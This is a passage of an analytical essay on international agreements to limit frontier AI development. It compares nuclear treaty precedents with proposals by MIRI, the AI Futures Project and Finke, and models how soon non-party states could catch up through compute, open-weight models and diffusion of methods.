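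The states that left the mine ban also gave up little military protection. Under New START the United States benefited directly from Russia's limits, whereas Finland had never worried about mines held by other parties to the ban, such as Latvia or Portugal. The parties had joined mainly to protect civilians, who make up most of the people that mines kill and injure, and to stigmatise the weapon everywhere. Norway, which also borders Russia, stayed in for that reason, and its foreign minister criticised Finland's decision.

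The mine ban's exit clause explains why the five left while they were still at peace. A party must give six months' notice and explain its reasons, but if it is at war when the six months end, it stays bound until the war is over. Ukraine, a party since 2006, therefore could not leave while it was at war, and in July 2025 it declared that it was suspending the treaty instead. The treaty does not provide for suspension, and several other parties objected. The ban still binds about 160 countries, whereas a single exit would have ended a treaty between two states.

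## AI agreements made and proposed by late 2026, and their terms for non-parties

In the nuclear cases, two states signed a treaty, and a non-party's weapons later gave one of them a reason to leave. No governments have yet agreed on limits to AI, so there is no comparable treaty to leave. The United States and China have agreed to talk about AI and to warn each other of serious incidents. Limits exist only in researchers' proposals, which differ most in how they would treat non-parties.

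### What the United States and China have agreed

American and Chinese officials discussed AI in September 2026, during trade talks in the United States. It was the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). President Xi Jinping then made a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September. At the end of the visit, the two governments announced that the dialogue would continue in November and that they would set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. The White House called the talks a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using President Trump's preferred name for AI, while the Chinese government called them an AI dialogue, as quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026).

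Some commentators likened the channel to the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow. But Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, pointed out that it is unclear which incidents would be serious enough to report, or what each side would tell the other. Neither government had said who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*.

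US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the plans for November in a speech in New York on the 10th. He expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment "firmly in command", according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He did not mention limits on development. Trump had said at the September summit he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership in AI.

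The November session may not have taken place. EconoTimes still described it as due on 17 November. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen two days later, and the Chinese account of their meeting, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), does not mention a session or any result from one.

Bessent told CNBC the day after the Shenzhen meeting that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions" (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). The Chinese account includes Xi's call for both countries to guard against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control, but nothing about military decisions. According to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen,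 2026), neither side has explained how the understanding will work. The understanding goes further than a November 2024 statement by President Biden and Xi, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons.

None of this stops either country from building more capable AI, so a third state's progress gives neither of them much reason to withdraw. A Chinese warning about a runaway model would be just as useful to the United States if India were catching up. The military understanding is more vulnerable to what third states do. If Russia let AI systems fire without human approval, and they reacted faster as a result, American and Chinese commanders might come to see their own restraint as a handicap.

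The two governments are also still trying to outpace each other. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad. Bessent said afterwards that American laboratories needed to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. An AI limit would require both governments to stop trying to outpace each other, at least temporarily.

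### A halt led by the United States and China

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit, made the strictest of the three proposals. Its researchers believe that AI much smarter than humans would probably cause human extinction if anyone built it with present methods. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a halt that could last for decades, until researchers know how to make such systems safe.

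Their limit is on training compute, which they measure as the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model.

- Nobody could train a model with more than 10²⁴ operations.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations, developers would need approval and would train under monitoring.
- Below 10²² operations, developers could train freely.

Some models that were already public in 2025 were trained with more compute than the upper threshold allows. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, four times the limit, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B took about five times as many as the limit. People could still use existing AI under the proposal. Scher and colleagues chose a low threshold because nobody knows how much training makes a model dangerous, and setting it too high could be disastrous.

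To enforce the limit, the coalition would find the world's AI chips and monitor their use. Intelligence and police agencies would trace existing chips through sales records, electricity use, whistleblowers and inspections. Tracking new chips would be easier because only a few companies make them. Owners would have to keep any set of chips with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, at a monitored site.

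If an H100 performs 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, about half its theoretical maximum at low precision, 16 of them would reach the monitoring threshold in about a week and the upper threshold in two years. A state outside the agreement that had 1,000 of these chips would pass the upper threshold in under 12 days. At 2025 prices, the 1,000 chips would cost about $31 million, not counting buildings, power and staff.

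Most governments could afford a training run of 10²⁴ operations, so a limit that low increases the number of states that could exceed it. A high limit, near the scale of the largest training runs, would leave only a few non-parties able to exceed it but would allow more dangerous models. Exceeding 10²⁴ operations would not by itself produce a dangerous model, since companies have already trained models with more. The coalition would therefore have to decide which outside projects were threatening and which merely broke a rule their owners had never accepted.

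A cap on compute also doesn't stop developers from using better algorithms to get a more capable model from the same number of operations. Scher and colleagues would therefore restrict some AI research as well. Non-parties could weaken the agreement in this second way, because a researcher in a country outside it could publish a more efficient training method that anyone with a few hidden chips could use.

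Scher and colleagues accept that the halt must cover every country, because an agreement between the United States and China alone would last only until the next developer caught up. They expect most states to join once those states understand the risks, given the influence of the United States and China. The coalition could offer hesitant states security benefits and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. It would withhold AI chips and chipmaking supplies from states that still refused, and could impose sanctions and visa bans. As a last resort, it would disrupt their AI projects.

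Sanctions have a mixed record. North Korea tested an intercontinental missile in 2017 even though the United States and China had both voted for UN sanctions on it from 2006 onwards. But North Korea could make or smuggle what it needed for a missile, whereas no state can quickly learn to make leading AI chips. An embargo would be less effective against a state that already held thousands of chips when the agreement began, because it would only stop that state from buying more.

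Disruption raises legal and military problems. A non-party that trains a large model breaks no promise. The UN Charter bans the use of force except in self-defence or with the Security Council's authorisation, which Russia, Britain and France could each veto. Several likely non-parties also have nuclear weapons. Even in 1963, before China had a bomb, Khrushchev did not take up Kennedy's idea of joint action against China.

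Scher and colleagues acknowledge other drawbacks, including the loss of America's lead, leaks of sensitive information through inspections and some risk of authoritarian abuse. They also say the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist. They accept these drawbacks because they consider even a 10 per cent chance of extinction unacceptable. A reader who thinks the risk is much smaller would have little reason to support sabotage in a country that had not signed the agreement.

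### Plan A and the chip-making states

The AI Futures Project, an American forecasting group known for its 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, published *Plan A* in July 2026. Under the plan, the US and China would make a deal in 2029, and AI development would pause in 2035. The deal would expand to include every state with a major AI programme or a role in the chip supply chain.

That rule selects members by their ability to undermine the deal, which makes sense for a limit that depends on chips. The Netherlands has no leading AI developer, but a Dutch company, ASML, is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. Taiwan makes most of those chips, South Korea makes most of the fast memory used with them, and Japan makes many of the materials. If all four belonged, a non-party would struggle to build a large data centre from new parts. It could still use chips it already owned,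 and it could buy more during the six years between the deal and the pause unless the members restricted sales early.

Taiwan would be the most awkward member to admit. China regards it as part of its territory and objects when it joins organisations open only to states. Both have belonged to the World Trade Organization since 2002, with Taiwan as a "separate customs territory", so negotiators have a precedent for including both.

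In November 2026 the United States signed an agreement on AI-related supply chains with nine other countries, but not China. Controls on chips could one day also enforce a joint limit on AI, though China would first have to trust a system that the United States had built partly to hold it back.

### Finke's treaty and its exit clause

Finke assumes a larger founding group, the NATO members and China. This includes Britain, France, Germany and the Netherlands but not Japan, South Korea, India, Israel or Russia. Finke expects the signatories to press other states to join, and thinks every state able to host frontier AI development would probably agree, but he also plans for the possibility that some stay out.

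He also assumes that the signatories cannot shut down each other's data centres. Other writers have imagined chips that run only with the consent of several governments, so that any one government could stop the others' chips by withholding its key. Without such a system, a great power would comply mainly to protect its reputation, and a treaty that kept it in a losing position would give it a reason to cheat.

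The treaty would cap training compute for five years. A new organisation, set up at the start, would use that time to work out when AI development could safely continue. The signatories could then raise the cap in steps, and a high enough cap would in effect end the treaty. Finke looked at agreements from the Washington Naval Treaty to the Paris Agreement and found none that set exact conditions for ending the whole treaty. Their exit terms mainly covered how a dissatisfied state could leave.

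A fixed term is easy to verify, and governments are used to it. But developers who expected the cap to lapse could spend the last year preparing for a rapid expansion, and companies would know when to lobby against renewal.

Finke would let a signatory leave early on only one ground, that a non-party might reach the frontier. Other grounds for leaving matter less in a five-year treaty. A government that decides AI is safer than it had thought can wait for the organisation's findings, and one whose partner cheats can suspend the treaty under general treaty law. But a non-party can catch up before the term ends without breaking any rule.

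A withdrawal clause also has drawbacks. It may start a dispute about whether a withdrawal was legitimate, as North Korea's departure from the Non-Proliferation Treaty did. It also tends to be broader than its purpose requires. If it used the usual wording about extraordinary events and supreme interests, a government that wanted to escape the cap could use a non-party's data centre as a pretext. A narrower clause could name the permitted ground, such as a training run above the limit by a state outside the treaty. But the signatories would have to prove that the run had happened, and in 1938 the naval powers could not prove what Japan was building.

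Finke derives the notice period from a scenario in which a non-party that was well behind obtains enough chips for a training run at the treaty's limit and starts to build a data centre for them. The signatories need to be free of the limit before it catches up. The fastest planned construction of a gigawatt data centre takes 12 months, but the fastest that anyone has built a frontier facility is about four months. Finke therefore recommends four months' notice. This is fairly short, since a little over a quarter of the 86 international agreements in a study he cites had shorter notice periods.

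Four months is enough in the fastest case only if a signatory detects the construction and gives notice on the day it begins. The table below, an original illustration, gives the time from the day the signatory is free of the limit to the day the newcomer finishes building. A negative number means the newcomer finishes first.

| Newcomer's building time | Delay before the signatory gives notice | Margin with four months' notice | Margin with six months' notice |
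|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | None | 8 months | 6 months |
| 12 months | 6 months | 2 months | 0 |
| 4 months | None | 0 | −2 months |
| 4 months | 2 months | −2 months | −4 months |

A small negative margin might not matter, because the newcomer still has to train its model after the building is finished, which can take months. The signatories would already have large data centres running existing AI and could switch them to training as soon as the notice expired. They could also prepare during the notice period, as the United States could have done before it left the INF Treaty.

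The calculation depends on where the signatories set the limit. Finke assumes a limit that takes roughly a whole frontier data centre to reach, and he warns that a lower one would shorten the building time. Under the limit that Scher and colleagues propose, a non-party would need only about a thousand chips, which might already be running in a university or a commercial data centre. In that case it would have nothing to build, and four months' notice would come too late. A low limit therefore requires either reliable monitoring of non-parties as well as signatories, or a way to stop non-parties.

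### Choosing between coercion and exit

| | Founders | Limit | Response to non-parties |
|---|---|---|---|
| US-China halt (2025) | United States and China | No training above 10²⁴ operations, possibly for decades | Recruit, reward, sanction, and disrupt dangerous projects as a last resort |
| *Plan A* (2026) | United States and China | Deal in 2029, pause in 2035 | Admit states with major AI programmes or a part in the chip supply chain |
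| Finke's treaty (2026) | NATO members and China | Cap on training compute for five years | Press them to sign, and let signatories leave if one nears the frontier |

All three favor admitting a capable state over leaving it outside. They differ on what to do if it refuses to join, and much of this disagreement comes from different views of the danger.

If advanced AI is mainly a source of military and economic power, a signatory can respond to a non-party's progress by advancing its own AI, so leaving an agreement works much as it did for missiles. But if the danger is that people lose control of the AI, building a second dangerous system makes everyone less safe. A government that believed this would have no use for an exit clause and would want to stop the non-party's project, which is why the agreement proposed by Scher and colleagues goes as far as disrupting such projects. A state that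 left that agreement would presumably be treated like one that had never joined.

Finke agrees that AI could endanger all of humanity, which makes his exit clause harder to justify. A signatory that leaves to stay ahead of a newcomer restarts the race the treaty was meant to stop. The best defence of the clause is that great powers would not sign without one, just as the Joint Chiefs and the Senate would not have accepted the 1963 test ban without a right to leave. The signatories might also never use it. They could cite the clause to warn a non-party that its data centre would bring the United States and China back into the race, though this would deter only a state that expected to lose that race.

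The escalator clause in the 1936 naval treaty tied its limits to what non-parties did. Neither Finke nor Scher and colleagues propose such a link, but both would let the parties change the limit. Finke would raise it as the world became better prepared for AI, and Scher and colleagues would adjust it as more became known about which training runs were dangerous. An escalator clause for AI might let the parties train up to the level a non-party had reached, but no further, while keeping their inspections and most of their restraint. It would suit a government worried about falling behind, but not one worried about losing control of AI, because each rise would increase that danger and the most reckless non-party would in effect set everyone's limit.

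### The case for few founders, and the view from outside

The United States and China are home to most frontier AI development, so an agreement between them would cover most of the problem immediately, while an agreement without either would achieve little. Scher and colleagues would put the two in charge of an executive council, which could later admit other states with significant power or leverage over AI. They would keep the council small mainly because the parties may need to change the agreement's limit quickly as algorithms improve, and each additional state with a veto would slow this down. They also worry that the longer governments wait, the more chips will spread and the harder any limit will be to enforce.

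The 1963 test ban supports part of this argument. Three governments negotiated it in less than two weeks, after years of inconclusive talks in larger groups. More than a hundred other states signed within months, but most of them had no prospect of testing a nuclear weapon. France and China, whose signatures would have mattered, refused to sign. A US-China limit could likewise attract many members without the few capable states it needed.

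China has objected to small groups that excluded it. Asked about the American supply-chain agreement on 16 November 2026, the foreign ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning called AI the common wealth of humanity and said countries should not form closed and exclusive circles around it, according to a Chinese news agency report (曾, *外交部：关于中美元首会晤双方保持着沟通*, 2026). When asked in September whether the dialogue with Washington would be enough to govern AI worldwide, another spokesman, Guo Jiakun, replied that China wanted the United Nations to be the main channel, while continuing to talk to the Americans (Xinhua, *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue*, 2026). If China helped to found a two-country council, it would have to defend the kind of arrangement it now criticises.

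Other governments worry more about access to AI than about being left out of a particular meeting. India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, told the Paris AI summit in February 2025 that governing AI also meant ensuring access for all, especially in the Global South, where computing power, talent and data were scarcest. A cap on training would make that gap harder to close. American and Chinese companies could keep the powerful models they had already trained, but if India joined, an Indian company could not lawfully train an equal one. Indian companies could download and adapt open-weight models, which would reduce the disadvantage, but they would depend on what foreign developers had released before the cap took effect.

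India has made a similar objection before. The Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises as nuclear-weapon states only the five countries that had tested a bomb before 1967. After India's 1998 tests, Jaswant Singh, an adviser to the prime minister who soon became foreign minister, attacked this division in a *Foreign Affairs* essay called "Against Nuclear Apartheid". India and Pakistan never joined the treaty. Both built arsenals despite sanctions and export controls, and they now have about the same number of warheads.

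The comparison is limited because the nuclear powers told India to go without a weapon that they kept for its military value, whereas the founders of an AI halt would be giving up systems that they also wanted. The founders could make the bargain fairer by sharing the benefits of existing models or by giving important newcomers a vote on the limit. But if states with large AI programmes get seats, a government that wants a say and has a few years before the agreement begins has a reason to build such a programme first.

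## Whether other states' progress would break a US-China limit on AI

A government that builds a large AI programme to earn a seat in an agreement could instead stay outside and keep building. If the United States and China had stopped at some level of capability, that government would in time reach the same level, and the two parties would face the choice the United States faced over missiles. How soon this happens depends on how far behind the other states are and how fast they can advance after the leaders stop.

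### The estimate of "a couple of years"

Scher and colleagues expect that a pause by both the US and China, without global enforcement, would fail once the next closest developer caught up, "likely in a couple of years". They think an American pause alone might last about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up.

The reasoning behind this claim is strong. Catching up is easier than leading, because the follower knows that the level is attainable, and that level stops rising once the leaders stop. Catching up also takes less computation over time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the operations needed to train a model of a given capability by two-thirds every year. Suppose the leaders stop at a model that took 10²⁷ operations to train (an invented figure). If an H100 chip performs 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, a developer needs about 129,000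 of them to train that model in 90 days. Two years later it would need about 14,000, and after five years about 530, which would cost some $17 million at 2025 prices.

The agreement could also fail before any non-party had caught up. Suppose the United States expects a non-party to catch up in month 24 and needs six months to restart its own development. It would then have a reason to leave by month 18. China, foreseeing this, would want to be ready by then too, and its preparations would look like cheating to the United States.

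The two-year estimate is much less well supported than the reasoning. Scher and colleagues' only source for it is *AI Trends*, a page where Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, charts the scores of leading models from each country. The page makes no forecast, so the estimate is the researchers' own reading of the chart as it stood in 2025. That reading is hard to check because Artificial Analysis now charts a newer index. The researchers' six-month estimate for China has held up better, since Finke assumes a gap of about seven months.

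A country's lag on a chart of scores is also different from the time it would need to catch up. If its best model matches what the leaders had 18 months ago, it might need more or less than 18 months to close the gap once the leaders stopped, depending on where its progress had been coming from.

### How much computing power other states have

Since 2022, 72 per cent of the world's AI computing power has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, including the chips China makes itself. These estimates are based on customs records and come from *Geopolitics of AI*, by the research institute Epoch AI. That leaves about 18 per cent for all other countries. An older dataset, in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), gave the United States 75 per cent and China 15, which left 10 per cent for the rest. The two datasets count different things, so the difference does not necessarily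 mean that other countries are gaining.

The 18 per cent of the world's AI computing power outside the United States and China is still a lot of chips. According to *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026), the 60 or so largest AI data centres, finished or under construction in July 2026, have the capacity of about 12 million H100s and make up about 27 per cent of the world's AI computing power. That implies a world total of about 44 million, with about eight million outside the two countries. This estimate is rough because it combines two datasets, but even a tenth of those eight million would be enough for several training runs of the size in the example above.

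Those chips are spread over dozens of countries, however, and many belong to foreigners. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. All five run data centres abroad. Liu and Turobov (2026) warn in *AI supply chain country report*, a survey of 47 countries and territories, that a government does not necessarily control an activity that takes place on its territory or is run by a company headquartered there. Google DeepMind, one of the world's leading AI laboratories, is based in Britain but owned by an American company. A government could seize an American data centre on its soil, but would then have to manage without new chips, spare parts or software support. The share that a non-party could use for a project Washington opposed is therefore probably well below 18 per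 cent.

Other states also use little of their computing power to build leading models. Poleg writes in *Old/New* that the United States and China account for nearly all the estimated training compute for frontier models in Epoch AI's database. Conffab's *State of the AI Model Landscape*, which summarizes a talk on Artificial Analysis's rankings, describes those two countries as dominant and names France, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates as notable contributors. France has the start-up Mistral, South Korea has LG and several rivals, and Abu Dhabi funds the laboratory that makes the Falcon models. Japanese and Indian companies also train models, many of them mainly for their own countries' languages.

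The three countries named in the talk all have close ties to the United States. France and South Korea are treaty allies, and the Emirates have long hosted American forces and depend on American chips. They are more like West Germany in 1987, which gave up its missiles to help its ally's treaty, than like Japan in 1936. India and Russia would be harder to persuade, since both have nuclear weapons and long experience of resisting outside pressure.

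### The floor set by downloadable models

When a limit began, every state would have at least the best open-weight model released by then, because anyone can download such a model and its developer cannot take it back. A non-party could therefore start from that model even if its own were worse.

That floor is close to the frontier. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) counts the days since a publicly available closed model first matched each open-weight model's score. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Kimi was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November, and the lag grows every day until someone releases a better open model.

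Other measurements mostly give longer lags.

- In May 2026 Epoch AI found an average lag of four months since January on its own index of general ability.
- For cyber skills, the lag was six to seven months in October 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.
- Britain's AI Security Institute, in AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, put it at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025.
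- An analysis of 17 benchmarks, *How far behind are open models?*, found a gap of four to six months on tests whose questions are public and eight to ten on tests whose questions are secret.

The secret tests are probably the better guide, because developers can tune a model to questions they have seen. Willison's *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026) reported that Kimi scored 55 on another Artificial Analysis index at its launch in October, behind only one closed model, which scored 58. A non-party that relied on that score might find its new model weaker in practice than it had expected. Raschka notes that the leading companies may also have stronger unreleased models. If the parties stopped at the level of those models, the floor would be further below the frontier than any public comparison suggests.

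Since Chinese and American companies make the best open-weight models, a US-China limit would also keep the models available to other states from improving much. The parties would mainly have to worry about what their own companies released in the last months before the limit began. They could not do much about models already in circulation, many of which people could run without a data centre that inspectors could find. In 2025 Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched the best models from no more than a year earlier.

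A state that downloads a model can use it, but needs its own engineers, data and chips to train the next one. The model can help by writing code and producing training data, but a state with few chips will still improve it slowly. Even a small gap in capability can therefore take a long time to close. A non-party that starts three months behind the leaders but moves at an eighth of their speed would need 24 months to reach the leaders' starting point.

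### Catching up with a leader that has stopped

In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models how long a follower takes to catch a leader that has paused. The follower advances by doing its own research and by learning from the leader's methods, which Gan calls diffusion. Each month, diffusion closes a fixed share of the remaining gap.

While the leader keeps moving, the gap stays wide and the follower has plenty to copy. After the leader stops, the gap narrows and there is less left to learn, until the follower depends almost entirely on its own research. It therefore slows down as it approaches. If its own research speed is constant, its catch-up time is

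T = −r · ln(1 − d) / d

Here r is the number of months the follower would need to close the gap if it kept the speed it had on the day the leader stopped, and d is the share of that speed due to diffusion. (Gan writes the formula with the ratio of diffusion to own research, which is equivalent.) If a follower copies almost nothing, d is near zero and its catch-up time is about r.

Gan considers two countries that are both parties to an agreement and does not apply the formula to a non-party. Doing so means treating the United States and China as a single leader that has stopped. Here r is 24 months, to match the "couple of years".

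- If 80 per cent of the non-party's progress comes from diffusion, T = 24 × 1.609 ÷ 0.8, or about 48 months.
- If half of it does, T = 24 × 0.693 ÷ 0.5, or about 33 months.

In the 80 per cent case, the non-party closes ten months of the gap in the first year, fewer than seven in the second, a little over four in the third and three in the last. A state that has relied on copying therefore slows the most when the leaders stop, even if it had looked like a close rival.

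Nobody has measured d, the share of a follower's progress that comes from diffusion, for any country. Gan infers it from judgments by the AI Futures Project, which wrote *Plan A*. The group suggested that a follower four to eight months behind would need roughly 12 months to catch a leader that had halted. For that to be true, diffusion would have to supply between 58 and 94 per cent of the follower's progress. An error in the 12-month estimate would therefore make this range wrong.

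### What growing computing power does to the estimate

The formula leaves out the growth of computing power, but Gan's full model assumes that each country's computing power doubles every six months. Research has diminishing returns, so this doubles research capacity only once a year. A follower that is six months behind and gets 81 per cent of its progress from diffusion then needs 12 months to catch the leader if it starts on the first day of the pause.

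If the follower also pauses and starts catching up later, it has the same gap to close but more chips to close it with. Its catch-up time falls to 8.61 months after a year of compliance and to 5.74 months after two. Neither country's models improve during the pause, so an observer who compared only the models would not see that the follower could now catch up faster.

Those shorter times apply to a party that has been waiting. A non-party would start at once, but its computing power might grow too. The table below, also an original calculation, extends the worked example using a starting lag of 24 months and the growth rate in Gan's model. It leaves out the help that better models give to research, which would shorten every figure.

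| Non-party's own research capacity | Diffusion after the leaders stop | Catch-up time if d = 0.8 | Catch-up time if d = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | Continues | 48 months | 33 months |
| Constant | Ends at once | 120 months | 48 months |
| Doubles every year | Continues | 27 months | 20 months |
| Doubles every year | Ends at once | 36 months | 23 months |

If a non-party's research capacity keeps doubling, most of the extra time disappears, leaving about two years again. Scher and colleagues may therefore be right, but only for a non-party that can keep buying chips. In the third row, where d is 0.8, freezing the non-party's research capacity would add about 21 months, while cutting off everything it could learn from the leaders would add about nine.

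For a follower only six months behind, Gan finds that slowing diffusion causes more delay than slowing the growth of the follower's research capacity. Halving diffusion adds 2.9 months to the 12 it needs to catch up, while halving growth adds 1.3. Growth compounds, so slowing it matters more when the follower has further to go. Governments worried about each other would therefore do best to guard their methods, while those worried about a distant non-party would do better to control chips.

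Gan also calculates that the two countries could sustain their agreement for 18.9 months in the main example. That limit concerns secret advances by a party. Neither country will spend more on monitoring than it gains from the agreement. As the catch-up time shrinks, inspectors have to find a cheat sooner, which costs more. At month 18.9, the catch-up time falls below 6.89 months, and enough monitoring to deter cheating costs more than the agreement is worth. If monitoring costs half as much, the agreement can last until month 31.8, and if it costs twice as much, the two countries never sign. These dates depend on illustrative values Gan chose for survival and control.

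A non-party has promised nothing, so the parties cannot deter it by threatening to expose violations. They would still have to monitor it, which would take some of the money and attention they needed for monitoring each other. A non-party could therefore end the agreement sooner even if it never came close to catching up.

### Copying and the spread of methods

A state that wanted missiles had to build each one, even if it had the plans. An AI method is very easy to pass on, and it spreads through published papers, staff who change jobs and the answers that models give. AI researchers are also less geographically concentrated than chips. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds that AI research is becoming more geographically distributed, and that Switzerland and Singapore have the most AI researchers per head. In this respect, other states' progress seems more likely to weaken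 an agreement on AI than one on missiles.

A non-party that develops AI by copying the leaders would probably slow down if the United States and China stopped, because they would no longer be producing methods for it to learn from. China's missile programme, by contrast, did not slow down after the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed their missiles. This is the most important difference between the two cases, and it favours an AI agreement.

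The advantage might not last. A non-party could spend years absorbing what the leaders had already published, and it could hire their researchers. Scher and colleagues think that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance frontier AI, and they propose banning much of that work in the countries that sign. Some of those people would want to continue it somewhere legal. If a few hundred of them moved to Abu Dhabi or Bangalore, a state that had only copied others' work could start doing its own research, which shortens the catch-up time in the worked example. The parties could offer these researchers other work or restrict their travel, though a democracy would find travel restrictions hard to justify.

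The size of d matters most here, and researchers can learn something about it before any agreement exists by watching what happens if leading companies publish less. If the best models from France or South Korea then fall further behind, those countries were relying heavily on diffusion. If their lag stays the same, they were doing more for themselves than the model assumes, or they may have been copying from open-weight models instead of papers.

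### Chips

Stocks of chips grow faster than stocks of missiles. The world's AI computing power has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022 (Emberson, *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*). At that rate, non-parties would have about 11 times as much computing power in two years if they kept their present share. The total may not keep growing that fast, because the computing power sold each quarter has grown more slowly, by about 2.5-fold a year since 2024 (You, *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*).

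Governments also have reasons to buy chips that are unrelated to an agreement. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario about Europe's future in AI, argues that foreign governments would hesitate to cut off a continent that already owned a meaningful share of the world's AI computing power. A government that expected a limit on training would have even more reason to buy chips before it took effect.

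Non-parties buy their chips from companies in the United States and a few countries close to it, which gives the parties a form of control that the United States and Russia never had over Chinese missiles. China's experience suggests that these chips are hard to replace. Epoch AI expects Huawei, China's main maker of AI chips, to produce less than 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps 1 per cent by 2028 if it cannot get foreign memory. Huawei's data centre in Inner Mongolia has about 7 per cent of the capacity of the world's largest, in Tennessee. If China has managed only this much with its money and engineers, India or the Emirates could hardly do better within a few years. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) adds that export controls concentrate computing power in fewer places and so reduce the number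 of governments whose participation is crucial.

However, smugglers get chips past export controls. Epoch AI estimates that they had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. The middle estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of all China's AI computing power. Part of the evidence is that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of these exports. Smaller states could use the same smuggling routes, although under a US-China limit China would be helping to close them. They could also spread their chips across several sites. Scher and Thiergart warn that sites with perhaps 5,000 chips each could carry out one large training run together, and that inspectors might overlook them.

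An embargo leaves a state with the chips it already has, so the number of chips each likely non-party owned when the embargo began would matter more than how strict the embargo was. The trend so far is unfavourable, because American companies are free to sell to most of these states and have a strong incentive to do so.

### Speed, and the meaning of being overtaken

Governments had years to debate how to respond to other states' missile programmes. North Korea's first intercontinental missile test came almost 11 years after its first nuclear test, and China took about three decades to build its missile force in the INF range. For AI, all but one of the catch-up times in the worked example are four years or less, and a company has built a frontier data centre in about four months. The parties might have to decide on a response in less time than the United States spent discussing the ABM Treaty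 with Russia.

Followers may not advance as fast on their own as the frontier does. Open-weight models, the followers with the best records, have not been closing the gap in general ability. Epoch AI put their average lag at about three months in October 2025 and four in May 2026. They have kept up largely by learning from leading models that were still improving, and nobody has yet seen how they would do if those models stopped improving.

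What a non-party could do once it had caught up also matters. A missile could hit a runway as soon as a crew had it ready, whereas an AI system that matched the parties' best models would give a non-party only what the parties already had. In the terms of the earlier inequality, those existing models are a strong permitted alternative. The parties could run them on about 82 per cent of the world's AI computing power, so a non-party with somewhat better software on far fewer chips might still get less work done than they could.

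The parties could probably also retake the lead. In one of Gan's calculations, a follower advances secretly from the first day while the leader waits out a full 36-month pause. The follower passes the level at which the leader stopped, but the leader restarts on schedule and is first to build AI that surpasses human experts in every field, in month 39.6. The follower slows down once it is ahead because it has nobody to copy, and its own research runs at about 13 per cent of the leader's pace. Gan points out that being overtaken is decisive only if a temporary lead is valuable in itself. A small non-party would have fewer chips than the follower in that calculation, so the parties should be able to wait longer.

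This is reassuring only if no dangerous or decisive capability lies just beyond the level where the parties stopped. One model that could break into systems no other model could enter might matter more than thousands of copies of a weaker one. A model that could do most AI research by itself could make up for a shortage of human researchers. Scher and colleagues concede that nobody knows how long it would take to get from the present frontier to superintelligence. If the parties stopped five years short of it, a non-party that caught up would still have the hardest part to do, with no one to follow, but if they stopped six months short, they could not safely let it catch up. A lower limit gives a larger margin, but as the comparison of proposals showed, it also brings more states within reach of the limit.

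### Racing a non-party or stopping it

The United States and the Soviet Union never acted together against a third country's weapons. Moscow ignored Kennedy's hints about joint action against China in 1963, and Washington turned down a similar Soviet approach in 1970. Each side could see some advantage in a third country threatening the other. Chinese missiles aimed at American bases did not threaten Russia in the same way, and they tied down American forces that might otherwise have faced Russia.

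Two governments that feared losing control of AI would want to stop a non-party's project rather than race it, and they would have more ways to do so than the superpowers had against China. Together they could cut off a state's chips, its access to their models and much of its trade. A non-party's progress could then bring the two governments closer together.

This depends on both states fearing loss of control, and continuing to fear it when acting on that fear requires sacrifices. If China feared loss of control but the United States mainly feared Chinese power, a non-party's progress would push China towards joint action and the United States towards leaving. They might also disagree about which outsiders to stop. The United States would be reluctant to sabotage a French data centre, and China to help it sabotage a Russian one. Each might suspect the other of evading the limit by having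 its companies move researchers and chips to a friendly non-party. A foreign project that both had seen as an outside threat would then lead them to accuse each other of cheating, much as concerns about China's missiles became mixed with the dispute over Russia's violation in the last years of the INF Treaty.

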